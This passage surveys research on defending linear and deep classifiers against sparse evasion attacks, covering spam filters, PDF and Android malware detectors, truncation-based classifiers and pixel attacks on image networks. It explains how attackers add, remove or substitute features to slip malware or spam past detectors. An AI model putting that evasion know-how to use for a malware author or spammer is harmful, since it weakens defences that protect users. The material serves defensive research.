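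For spam, Demontis and colleagues used the TREC 2007 collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. They built a dictionary from the first 5,000 emails and kept the 200 words that best separated the two classes. The attacker could add or remove any of these words. For PDF malware, they used about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files, each described by 114 keyword counts. The attacker could only increase a count, up to the highest value seen in training. In both cases the attacker knew the classifier completely.

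They drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random from each collection, trained on half of them and tested on the other half. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, which is high when a classifier catches most malicious inputs while blocking few legitimate ones.

The infinity-norm machine's performance fell most slowly on both tasks as the number of changed words or keywords grew. The octagonal machine performed reasonably well under these changes and had far more zero weights. Demontis and colleagues concluded that the infinity-norm machine can drastically outperform the standard one under sparse attacks.

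The experiments also included attacks that altered a handwritten 9 from the MNIST collection, which has 784 pixels per image, until classifiers trained to tell 8s from 9s read it as an 8. The sparse attack could change pixel values by a total of 2,000 grey levels, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The dense attack could make a change with a length (ℓ2) of up to 250, or about nine grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. The infinity-norm and octagonal machines resisted the sparse attack better, and the standard and elastic-net machines resisted the dense one better. This fits the theory, although a single digit is only an illustration. The experiments did not include an attack that limits the change to each pixel separately, which is the kind that matches the 1-norm machine.

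The spam and PDF results are stronger evidence, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the penalty. Demontis and colleagues set the strength of each penalty by maximising the area under the curve on the training data, plus multiples of the share of zero weights and of a measure of how even the weights were. For spam, they multiplied evenness by 0.2, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 counted as much as a gain of 0.1 in the area under the curve. The infinity-norm machine therefore benefited both from a penalty that favours even weights and from tuning that rewarded them. Its advantage might be smaller if a developer tuned every classifier for accuracy alone.

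### Where weight evenness misleads

Demontis and colleagues measured evenness as the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by the product of the number of features and the ℓ∞ norm. It is 1 when all weights have the same absolute value, and 1 divided by the number of features when only one weight is non-zero. The three filters in the ten-feature example have evenness values of 0.2, 0.33 and 1, and those with higher values resist deletions better.

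Evenness was not a reliable indicator of security on the PDF data, where the octagonal machine had less even weights than the standard one but was more secure. The measure treats all weights alike, but this attacker could only add keywords. For example, a detector with weights of 5 on two keywords typical of malware and −0.1 on eight others has an evenness of only 0.22, yet an attacker who can't remove keywords lowers its score by just 0.1 with each one he adds. A detector with nine weights of 1 and one of −1 has a perfect evenness of 1, but each added occurrence of the keyword with the negative weight lowers its score by 1.

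Demontis and colleagues considered the problem negligible because the measure still helped them tune the classifiers. Zhang, Chan and colleagues reported a more serious weakness of the measure in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 examples each and found almost no correlation between evenness, calculated with a slightly different formula, and the average number of changes an attacker needed. They suggest that evenness fails because it depends only on the weights, not on the data.

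Evenness also doesn't depend on the threshold. If the filter with ten weights of 1 had a threshold of 9 instead of 4, two deletions would be enough to make the score negative, but the evenness would still be 1. An even filter can be fragile if its margins are small, so a developer should count the changes an attacker needs to make to actual messages rather than rely on the evenness of the weights.

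### Capping the weights of an Android malware detector

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) studied Drebin, a malware detector that examines Android apps without running them and is light enough to work on a phone. Drebin looks for particular strings in an app, such as a requested permission, a call to a system function or a web address. Each string is a feature with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and a linear support vector machine uses these features to classify the app.

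An attacker can fairly easily add features without affecting the app, for example by requesting an extra permission or putting a web address in code that never runs. Removing features is harder because the malware may stop working. Demontis and colleagues therefore simulated one attacker who could only add features, and a stronger one who could also remove features from the code but not from the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions.

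One defence limits the largest absolute weight. If an attacker changes K features by at most 1 each, the average drop in the score per change is at most the average of the K largest absolute weights, which can't exceed that limit.

Sec-SVM keeps the standard ℓ2 penalty and requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. Its designers describe this as essentially equivalent to adding an ℓ∞ penalty. Explicit bounds let a developer allow larger weights for features that are hard to change. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that the right bounds depend on the application.

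Demontis and colleagues used data from 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. They kept 10,000 of more than a million features and averaged results over ten runs, each with 30,000 training apps. Besides the standard SVM and Sec-SVM, they tested an ensemble that averaged 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features and 80% of the training apps. Averaging linear classifiers gives another linear classifier, with more even weights. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign apps.

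| Detector | Largest absolute weight, on average |
|---|---|
| Standard | about 2.5 |
| Ensemble | about 1 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 |

An attacker with full knowledge had to change two features to cut the standard detector's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to cut Sec-SVM's to the same level. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio of the two figures is 7.5. On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the other two detectors. The ensemble detected the most, above 96%, so making the weights moderately more even can improve accuracy as well as resistance.

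The bounds also changed the attacker's methods. The standard detector was easiest to fool by adding features. In Sec-SVM, the tuning procedure chose a looser bound for weights that indicate malware than for those that indicate a benign app, so the attacker gained little from adding features. The most effective changes were mostly removals, such as taking out a call, found in 46% of the malware, that reads the name of the phone's network operator. Removals are more likely to break an app, so a count of changed features probably understates the improvement.

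No choice of weights helps once the attacker can change enough features. Demontis and colleagues simulated a mimicry attack, in which the attacker makes malware resemble benign apps without knowing the classifier. After many changes, the malware had almost the same features as the benign apps. No learning algorithm could separate them well, because the features were too easy to manipulate.

One response is to use only features that the attacker can't remove. A version of Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest did this, but it detected significantly less unaltered malware.

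### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Developers often discard most features before training, and an ℓ1 penalty automatically discards features during training. The usual criterion is how well a feature predicts the label, which has little to do with how easily an attacker can change it.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) compares the features that an ℓ1 penalty selects for PDF malware detectors with conserved features, which the malware can't lose without ceasing to work. When the penalty selected as many features as there were conserved ones, it picked only three conserved features in two of the detectors and only one in a third detector.

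Zhang and colleagues proposed a feature selection method that takes the attacker into account. It starts with no features. For each feature it could add, it trains a classifier, simulates attacks on it, and measures the accuracy and the average number of changes needed for evasion. It then keeps the feature with the best weighted sum of the two and repeats. This takes much more computing time than ordinary selection, but a developer has to do it only before deployment.

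In tests on TREC 2007 spam with a pool of 500 words and a linear support vector machine, the method always caught significantly more altered spam than ordinary selection did, whether it selected 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. The two did not differ significantly on unaltered mail. However, an attacker who knew the selected words, but had to train his own copy of the filter on 500 emails, could still evade the real one almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

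The PDF malware experiments used a kernel classifier and started from all the features, removing one at a time. The attack-aware method again did better in most cases, but the results varied more, and many of the differences were not statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge. The method tended to keep keywords that occur more often in malware, which makes sense when the attacker can add keywords but not remove them.

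A smaller feature set is especially risky when one feature can stand in for another. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", or "clearance" with "claerance", and keep his message intact. If the filter has a weight for "money" but has discarded "cash", the substitution changes the filter's score as much as deleting "money" would, without weakening the message. An attack model that treats every removed word as damage to the message therefore overestimates what the spammer loses.

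Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on three data sets, including the Enron emails, and varied the number of features. The number that minimised error tended to be higher under evasion than without an attacker, so a developer who chooses it using unaltered data will tend to include too few features. Substituting words could increase error more sharply, particularly when each word had many substitutes.

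A simple remedy is to combine interchangeable words into one feature, which is 1 if any of them occurs. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. In the ten-feature example, the weights 5 and 5 would be a much better choice if each feature stood for a group of words, because the attacker would have to remove the idea from the message, not just a word.

Their other approach keeps the ℓ1 penalty but trains on the emails that attackers would send in response to the filter. Each spam email in the training set represents what a spammer would ideally send. The program finds the smallest change that gets the email past the current filter, and if that change is within the spammer's limit, the altered email replaces the original in the training loss. An exact solution is impractical, so Li and Vorobeychik group the spammers into 100 clusters and add new attacks step by step.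 The penalty can then remove useless features while the loss accounts for the attacker, which the ℓ1 norm does badly on its own.

### The case for ℓ1

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion about ℓ1. They argue that comparing classifiers by the absolute number of changes is unfair when one has many more features than the other, and that changes should be measured relative to the maximum possible. By this measure, they found that linear classifiers became more robust when an ℓ1 penalty removed features.

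The ten-feature example shows how the choice of measure can reverse the result. A spammer has to change both features used by the filter with weights 5 and 5 (100%), but only seven of the ten used by the filter with ten weights of 1 (70%). The relative measure therefore ranks the concentrated filter as safer, although the spammer can evade it by deleting only two words.

For a spammer, who wants to change as few words as possible, the absolute number of changes is the better measure. Relative change matters more if a second system checks for unusual inputs. Bao and colleagues found that attacked examples differed more clearly from genuine ones when the classifier used fewer features, which would help such a system.

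Their argument about noise holds under either measure. They generated ten examples of each of two classes that differed in only one feature, then added a second feature of pure noise. A support vector machine trained on both features fitted the noise, and its boundary was further from the ideal one than that of a machine trained on the useful feature alone. An attacker can exploit the gap between the learned boundary and the ideal one. Removing noise features can therefore improve resistance, whereas removing informative but redundant features means the attacker needs to change fewer words.

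An experiment by Wang and colleagues also appears to favour ℓ1. As attacks became stronger, classifiers with an ℓ1 penalty lost accuracy more slowly than those with an ℓ2 penalty. Bao and colleagues object that the attacker chose features at random. Random deletions make concentrated weights look much better than they are. An attacker who deletes the ten features in random order needs 7.3 deletions on average to remove both weights of 5, while a filter with ten weights of 1 always takes seven deletions. An attacker who knows the weights needs only two deletions against the concentrated filter.

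### Resistance, accuracy and short models

Sparse weights make a filter easier to interpret and reduce the computation it needs, but to resist sparse attacks, a filter must base its decisions on many features, some of them redundant. Demontis and colleagues describe this in the Android study as an implicit trade-off between security and sparsity. Accuracy can fall when evenly spread weights include noise, as in the example with eight useless features, or when a very sparse model leaves out useful features. Bao and colleagues likewise found that cutting the number of features could reduce accuracy.

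The ℓ∞ penalty or explicit bounds on the weights are the best supported choice for protecting a linear classifier against an attacker with a sum budget, if most features carry some information. When many features are noise or the model has to use few features, the octagonal penalty is more suitable because it limits the largest weights and still sets weak ones to zero. If dense attacks are more likely, Demontis and colleagues consider the standard support vector machine a good compromise, or the elastic-net version if the weights also need to be sparse.

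The strength of the penalty is harder to settle in theory, and developers usually choose it by testing. In their spam experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave as much importance as possible to resistance under simulated attack without reducing detection of unaltered spam by more than one percentage point. They measured that loss with 1% of legitimate emails blocked. A developer can use the same rule to choose ρ in the octagonal penalty or the bounds in a malware detector, provided the simulated attacker can make the same changes as a real one.

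## What changes when the attacker is limited only in the number of features?

A limit on the number of features doesn't restrict how far an attacker can change each one, so its effect depends on the range of the features. If no feature can change by more than 1, as with word presence, the penalty that matches the attack is the sum of the k largest absolute weights, where k is the number of features the attacker can change. If a feature can take any value, no penalty protects a linear classifier against even one change. To resist such a change, the classifier has to ignore extreme values, which a plain weighted sum can't do.

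### The top-k norm

Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker may change k of them. Changing feature i by δᵢ moves the score by wᵢδᵢ, which is at most |wᵢ| in either direction. These contributions add up, so the attacker does best by choosing the k features with the largest absolute weights. He can lower the score by at most

|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|,

where w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest absolute value, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. This sum is the top-k norm of the weights. For k = 1 it is the largest absolute weight, which is the ℓ∞ norm. When k equals the number of features, it is the sum of all the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm.

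The toy spam filter had weights of 2, 1.5, 1, −1 and −2, so its top-k norms are 2, 4, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The message "Click for your free prize" scored 3.5, so it withstands one change but not two. The attacker can lower the score by the full top-k norm for every k, because all the words with positive weights are present and all those with negative weights are absent. If the email already contained "meeting", he couldn't add that word again, and the top-k norm would overstate the damage.

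The three ten-feature filters from the comparison of penalties have these norms:

| Weights | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, then eight zeros | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 10 |
| ten 1s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The harmful message scored 6, so each filter fails at the smallest k whose norm exceeds 6. Spreading the weights evenly helps most when k is small, and the advantage disappears when the attacker can change all ten features.

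A limit on the number of changed features is not a norm, but the top-k norm is the dual of a norm. Consider an attacker who may change each feature by up to 1, with a total change of at most k. Spreading the changes over more than k features gains him nothing against a linear score, because the same total change does at least as much damage on the k features with the largest weights. This attacker's budget comes from a norm, so Ribeiro and colleagues' result for separate budgets applies, and training against k changes to every example means minimising the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin + top-k norm).

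The best weights also move between the two extremes. In the Gaussian model with class averages μ and −μ and equal noise on every feature, the best linear classifier for μ = (3, 2, 1, 0.1) is as follows, if each change is at most 1:

| Features the attacker may change | Best weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0.1 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1, 0.1 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |

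If the attacker can change only one feature, the best classifier caps its largest weight, as it would against a sum budget. The classifier does something different when the attacker can change four features: it moves every weight towards zero by up to 1 and drops the weak features, as it would against a dense attack. A spammer who changes two or three words out of 200 is much closer to the first case, in which the infinity-norm support vector machine did well.

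### Training against deleted features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers against an adversary who sets up to K features of each example to zero, choosing the features whose loss does the most harm. They had accidents in mind as much as attacks. A word such as "hurricane" may identify spam one month and vanish the next, and a camera's pixels may die. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) contrasts this adversary, who deletes the most informative features, with one limited by the total length of the change, who pushes an input straight towards the boundary.

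Deleting feature j removes y·wⱼxⱼ from the margin, so the worst deletion removes the K largest of these products. If s is their sum, the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − margin + s). For features that are 0 or 1, s is at most the top-K norm, and it is smaller when some features with large weights are absent from the example or already count against the correct label. Unlike the top-K norm, s depends on what the adversary can delete from each example.

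Training with s looks difficult, because the K largest products change whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis got round this by writing s as the smallest possible value of

Kz + v₁ + v₂ + …,

where no vⱼ is negative and z + vⱼ is at least as large as product j. If the products are 3, 2 and 1.5 and K = 2, then z = 2 costs 4, and the first product needs an extra 1. The total is 5, which equals 3 + 2. The computer can then minimise over z, the vⱼ and the weights together. The result is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Globerson and Roweis call their method FDROP. It keeps the usual ℓ2 penalty as well, and needs roughly one variable for every feature of every example, which they considered feasible for about a thousand of each.

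In an artificial test with 20 features, the rule that generated the labels gave one feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. Globerson and Roweis trained on complete data and then deleted the strong feature from a growing share of the test examples. The error of a standard support vector machine rose, while that of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. The test suited FDROP because its training had accounted for the loss of that feature. With handwritten digits, the worst-case deletion of 50 pixels from a five made it look as much as possible like a three.

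They also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example, as a broken sensor would. This assumption is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to train against such an adversary unless the number of possible feature combinations is small. An adversary who can delete different features from each example is also a better model of a spammer.

In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) replaced the ℓ2 penalty with a limit on the largest absolute weight, so that the classifier would not depend too heavily on any one feature. They also gave each feature a value and limited the total value of the features an attacker can delete, so that deleting an important feature can use up more of the limit.

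Dekel and Shamir's full training problem has a constraint for every set of features the adversary could delete. With 200 features and three deletions, that is more than 1.3 million constraints per example. They derived a much smaller linear program, in which the number of constraints is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. It has the same solution as the full problem when every feature counts equally. They report considerably better performance than FDROP. A faster method based on the perceptron was less accurate.

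The same program can handle features that the adversary replaces with random noise between −1 and 1, if the required margin is larger. The extra margin grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features, because random values partly cancel out. If the adversary chooses the values, he can make them all push in the same direction, so the margin needed grows in proportion to the number of corrupted features.

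### When a changed feature can take any value

If there is no limit on how far a feature can be changed, an attacker can flip a positive label by changing any one feature with a non-zero weight, whatever penalty the developer used in training. If the input's score is g and the feature's weight is w, adding −(g + 1)/w to the feature changes the score by −(g + 1), which makes it −1. For example, a malicious file with a score of 3.5 evades detection if the attacker inserts a keyword with a weight of −0.01 another 450 times. A stronger penalty may shrink the weight, but the attacker can still flip the label by inserting the keyword more times.

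A developer can restore a limited range by clipping each feature before computing the score, for example by counting no keyword more than ten times. The damage is then again at most the top-k norm times the width of the range. The range has to be wide enough to keep the information in ordinary inputs, and narrow enough that k extreme values can't outweigh everything else.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, state that every linear classifier has a robust error of exactly 1/2 once the attacker can change one feature. Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the worst allowed change. The figure looks too low, because if the classifier has any non-zero weight, the attacker can flip any label and the robust error is 1.

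A classifier whose weights are all zero has an error of 1/2. It gives every input the same label, so the attacker can't affect it, and it is right half the time because the two classes are equally common in the model. Delgosha and colleagues' figure of 1/2 is thus the lowest error a linear classifier can reach. When an ordinary norm limits the attack instead, the best classifier in this kind of model is often linear.

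### Filtering and truncation

Delgosha and colleagues proposed a nonlinear classifier, FilTrun, which starts from the weights that would be best if there were no attacker. When the noise is independent across features, each weight is the feature's average in the positive class divided by the variance of its noise. To classify an input when the attacker may change k features, FilTrun takes four steps:

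1. Discard the fragile features, which would give the attacker too much influence.
2. Multiply each remaining feature by its weight.
3. Sort these products and drop the k largest and the k smallest.
4. Add up the rest. The sign of the sum is the label.

The third step is truncation. Suppose seven features remain after filtering and the attacker may change one. He changes the sixth input from 1 to −200.

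| Feature | Weight | Original input | Original product | Product after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −100 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The plain sum falls from 8.3 to −92.2, so a linear classifier gives the wrong label. The truncated classifier drops the 3 and the −100 and adds up 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 4.8, so its label stays the same. Corrupting one of the first two features would lower the truncated sum further, but never below 3.3. If the attacker could corrupt two features while the classifier still dropped only one product at each end, a huge negative product would remain in the sum and change the label.

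Truncation works because an attacker who changes k features can't get an extreme value into the final sum. Any product outside the original range ends up among the k largest or the k smallest, so the classifier drops it. Delgosha and colleagues proved that the truncated sum of the attacked input differs from the plain sum of the original by at most 8k times the largest absolute product. Here the bound is 24, and the actual difference is never more than 5.

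Dropping products also discards genuine evidence. In the ten-feature filter with weights 5 and 5, truncation with k = 2 would remove both non-zero products from the harmful message and leave a sum of 0. With ten weights of 1, it would leave a sum of 6. Truncation therefore works only when the evidence is spread over many more than k features, so it could fail on short messages with only a few informative words.

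Filtering removes features that are individually too strong. In one of Delgosha and colleagues' examples, the first feature is more informative than the others, which are all alike. With a million features and noise of size 1, the first feature's average would be 0.01 and the others' about 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their analysis guarantees resistance to about 100 changes if the classifier keeps the strong feature and about 1,000 if it discards it. Keeping the strong feature raises the largest product, and therefore the bound on the attacker's influence, but adds very little to the total evidence.

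When the noise is independent, Delgosha and colleagues rank features by the size of their average relative to their noise. They discard the strongest features until the ratios of those discarded add up to about k times the logarithm of the total number of features. Removing the strongest features altogether can help against this attacker, whereas the best linear classifier against a sum budget only reduces their weights.

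### How many changes are too many

Delgosha and colleagues proved that, as the number of features goes to infinity, no classifier, linear or not, does better than FilTrun. The theorem assumes that both classes are Gaussian with known averages and variances, and that the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others (a diagonal covariance matrix). For correlated noise, they proved upper and lower bounds on the lowest possible error but have not shown that the two match.

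When all d features are equally informative, the attacker's budget has a sharp threshold at √d, up to logarithmic factors. Delgosha and colleagues scale the averages so that the best classifier has an error of about 16% without an attack, however large d is. The truncated classifier keeps this error if the attacker can change far fewer than √d features, but no classifier does better than guessing if the attacker can change far more.

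Above the threshold, the attacker wins by erasing information about the label, and he doesn't need to know the classifier. When a feature's value favours the true class, he may replace it with a random number between −1 and 1, and the more strongly it favours that class, the more likely he is to do so. He sets the probabilities so that the altered feature has the same distribution in both classes. With 10,000 features, each with an average of 0.01, he replaces about 80 per input, and a limit of 110 changes is nearly always enough.

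The threshold depends on each feature becoming weaker as the number of features grows, so that the total evidence stays fixed. If every added feature were as informative as the existing ones, the attacker would have to change a fixed share of all the features to erase the label. The square root is therefore not a rule for how many lost words or pixels a real classifier can withstand.

The guarantee below the threshold is also weak for realistic numbers of features. With a million equally informative features, √d is 1,000, but Delgosha and colleagues' upper bound on the error is below 50% only if the attacker changes five features or fewer. The classifier may do much better than the bound, which they designed to show how the error behaves as d grows.

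Some data have no sharp threshold. In another of their examples, the features come in groups of one, two, four and so on. Each group carries the same total evidence, so features in larger groups are individually weaker. The lowest possible error rises gradually with the budget, and is about 24% for a budget of about the fourth root of d. The classifier that achieves this discards features carrying half of the evidence, so its error is about 24% even without an attack. When the evidence is spread evenly, a classifier can resist attacks below the threshold without increasing its error on unattacked data, in the limit of large d.

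### Beyond Gaussian noise

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends the result to other kinds of noise. In its model, all features have the same average, and their noise is independent and follows the same known distribution. The classifier converts each value into a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the value favours one class over the other. It then drops the k largest and k smallest ratios and adds up the rest. It needs no filtering because no feature is stronger than another.

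The threshold is again near √d. The proof requires a smooth noise density that is positive everywhere, and limits on how quickly its logarithm changes. Delgosha and colleagues show that a large family of distributions, including the Gaussian, meets these conditions. The work is purely theoretical, and a filter's word counts would not satisfy its assumptions, because words differ in how common and how informative they are.

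### Truncated classifiers trained on attacks

In practice a developer doesn't know the data's distribution and has to learn the weights. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, proved that the developer doesn't need a separate filtering step in the Gaussian model with a diagonal covariance matrix. If training finds the weights with the lowest robust error for a truncated linear classifier, that classifier is as good as the best possible one in the limit of many features. Training can give the fragile features a weight of zero, which has the same effect as discarding them.

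Beliaev and colleagues then applied truncation to neural networks. Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and they replaced these sums with truncated ones in a five-layer network for MNIST digits. For CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, they inserted truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a standard image network. They had no theoretical justification for this second design.

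The networks were trained on images altered by Sparse-RS, an attack that searches randomly for a few pixels to change and uses only the network's outputs. Both the truncation and the training attack used k = 10. The table shows accuracy after adversarial training against an attacker who could send 5,000 queries and set pixels far outside their normal range.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | 3 pixels changed | 8 pixels changed |
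|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, adding truncation improved resistance and left accuracy almost unchanged. Both parts of the method mattered on MNIST, since the truncated network without adversarial training failed completely against 13 or more changed pixels. When the attacker's queries increased from 300 to 5,000, the truncated MNIST network's accuracy after eight pixel changes fell from 85.9% to 58.8%, so a longer or better search might lower it further.

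The range of the pixels matters as much here as it does for linear classifiers. Beliaev and colleagues used another method, the Pointwise Attack, to estimate how many pixels an attacker must change to fool a network on a typical image:

| Network | Values up to 100 times the normal range | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST, truncated | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 2 | 3 |
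| CIFAR, truncated | 11 | 17 |

On MNIST, truncation made a large difference when pixel values could go outside the normal range, but a much smaller one when they couldn't. The normal range is more realistic for most image classifiers, because an ordinary image file can't store a pixel 100 times brighter than white. On CIFAR, truncation made a large difference in both cases. Analysis by Synthesis, an earlier defence for MNIST, matched the truncated network in the normal range, where an attacker had to change 21 pixels to defeat either one. When values could go outside that range, changing a single pixel was enough to defeat Analysis by Synthesis.

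Truncation in the first layer limits how far a few pixels can move each unit's sum, but later layers can amplify the remaining change. The experiments therefore don't prove that the classifier's output on any particular image will withstand every such attack.

### How much training data truncation needs

A classifier can resist attacks on its training examples and still fail to resist attacks on new ones. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) bounds this risk for truncated linear classifiers. With enough training examples, adversarial training finds weights whose robust error on new inputs is close to the lowest that any truncated linear classifier can achieve. This holds for any data distribution, so it doesn't require Gaussian classes or independent features.

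The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times k, with an extra logarithmic factor. The proof was difficult partly because truncation uses different features for different inputs. Delgosha and colleagues handled this by expressing the sign of a truncated sum in terms of a finite number of ordinary weighted sums, for which bounds already existed.

Even if the bound's unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be too loose for a data set like MNIST. With 784 pixels, k = 10 and 60,000 training images, it would allow the error to exceed the best possible error by more than 100 percentage points. The theorem also compares the trained classifier only with other truncated linear classifiers, all of which may do badly on a given task. Finally, it assumes that training finds the worst change to every example and the weights that minimise the resulting number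 of errors, but attacks such as Sparse-RS only approximate the worst change.

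## How well do deep image classifiers withstand a few changed pixels?

Most deep image classifiers fail after an attacker changes about 2% of the pixels. Photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and one ordinary network classifies 0.1% of the photographs correctly after ten changes. Networks trained to resist dense attacks, which can change every pixel, classify at most 11.8% correctly after 20 changes. A network trained on sparse attacks classifies 58.0% correctly under the strongest attack on individual pixels, but an attack on small patches, with the same limit of 20 pixels, lowers this to 46.7%. These accuracies are upper limits because a better attack may find more failures.

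### How an attack searches for pixels

An attacker can sort the pixels by their effect on a linear score and change the top k. But in a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024, and each chosen pixel can take any colour.

The gradient helps to narrow the search. It gives the rate at which the network's score changes with each pixel value. For a linear classifier these rates are the weights, and they predict the effect of any change exactly. For a deep network they are reliable only for small changes, and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that if the gradient for a pixel changes at a rate of at most λ, the prediction for a colour pixel is wrong by at most 1.5λ. Partway through a search on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation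 between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel to the attack was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two networks trained on sparse attacks it was negative.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) introduced sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), which relies on the gradient throughout. It stores a possible colour change and a priority for every pixel. At each step it applies the changes to the k pixels with the highest priorities, then adjusts colours and priorities in the direction that should increase the loss. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps without success, it draws new priorities at random. One version adjusts the colours of only the chosen pixels, and another adjusts the colours of every pixel.

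Sparse-RS, the random search that Beliaev and colleagues used, needs no gradient. It swaps some of the k pixels for others chosen at random, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the change in loss helps the attacker. Zhong and Liu combined Sparse-RS with both versions of sPGD in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail, each with up to 10,000 steps.

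Gradient-guided random search (GRS), from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the two approaches in a single attack:

1. It draws new pixels at random, favouring those that the gradient ranks highly, and drops old ones that seem to contribute little.
2. It gives each new pixel the extreme colour that the sign of the gradient recommends.
3. It runs the network on the altered image and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. The margin here is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
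4. If the swap fails, it avoids those pixels until another swap succeeds or it runs out of untried ones.

The third step matters most. When GRS kept every swap, as sPGD does, the classifiers still got between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images right. A simple model explains why. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack needs ten of them among its 20, and the gradient carries no information. A search that keeps every swap succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

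Both sPGD and GRS need the network's gradient. An attacker without access to it can use Sparse-RS, or compute the changes on their own network. In Zhong and Liu's tests, 20-pixel changes that one version of sPGD computed on a VGG-11 network succeeded 43.9% of the time against a ResNet-18.

### Accuracy after 20 changed pixels

The table gives robust accuracy under GRS with 10,000 steps, on 1,000 or 2,000 test images per network. The two networks trained on sparse attacks, sAT and sTRADES, are Zhong and Liu's. sAT uses plain adversarial training, and sTRADES also penalises differences between its outputs on clean and attacked images. The clean accuracies come from Shirian and colleagues for XCiT and from Zhong and Liu for the other networks. Both sources report them for networks with the same training method and architecture as those in the table.

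| Trained against | Network | Clean accuracy | After 20 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | PreAct ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 4.6% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 5.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | WideResNet-28-10, modified loss | 92.2% | 3.4% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 92.4% | 3.1% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | XCiT-S12, a transformer | 90.1% | 8.5% |
| ℓ2 attacks | PreAct ResNet-18 | 90.6% | 7.9% |
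| ℓ2 attacks | ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 6.4% |
| ℓ2 attacks | WideResNet-28-10, generated images | 95.2% | 7.5% |
| ℓ2 attacks | WideResNet-28-10, data augmentation | 91.8% | 11.8% |
| Sparse attacks (sAT) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| Sparse attacks (sTRADES) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 58.0% |

The ordinary network, also a PreAct ResNet-18, was 6.0% accurate with five pixels changed and 0.1% accurate with ten. A similar ordinary network tested by Zhong and Liu was 93.9% accurate on unaltered images. High accuracy on unaltered images does not predict resistance. The WideResNet that reaches 95.2% on them falls to less than a tenth of that under attack.

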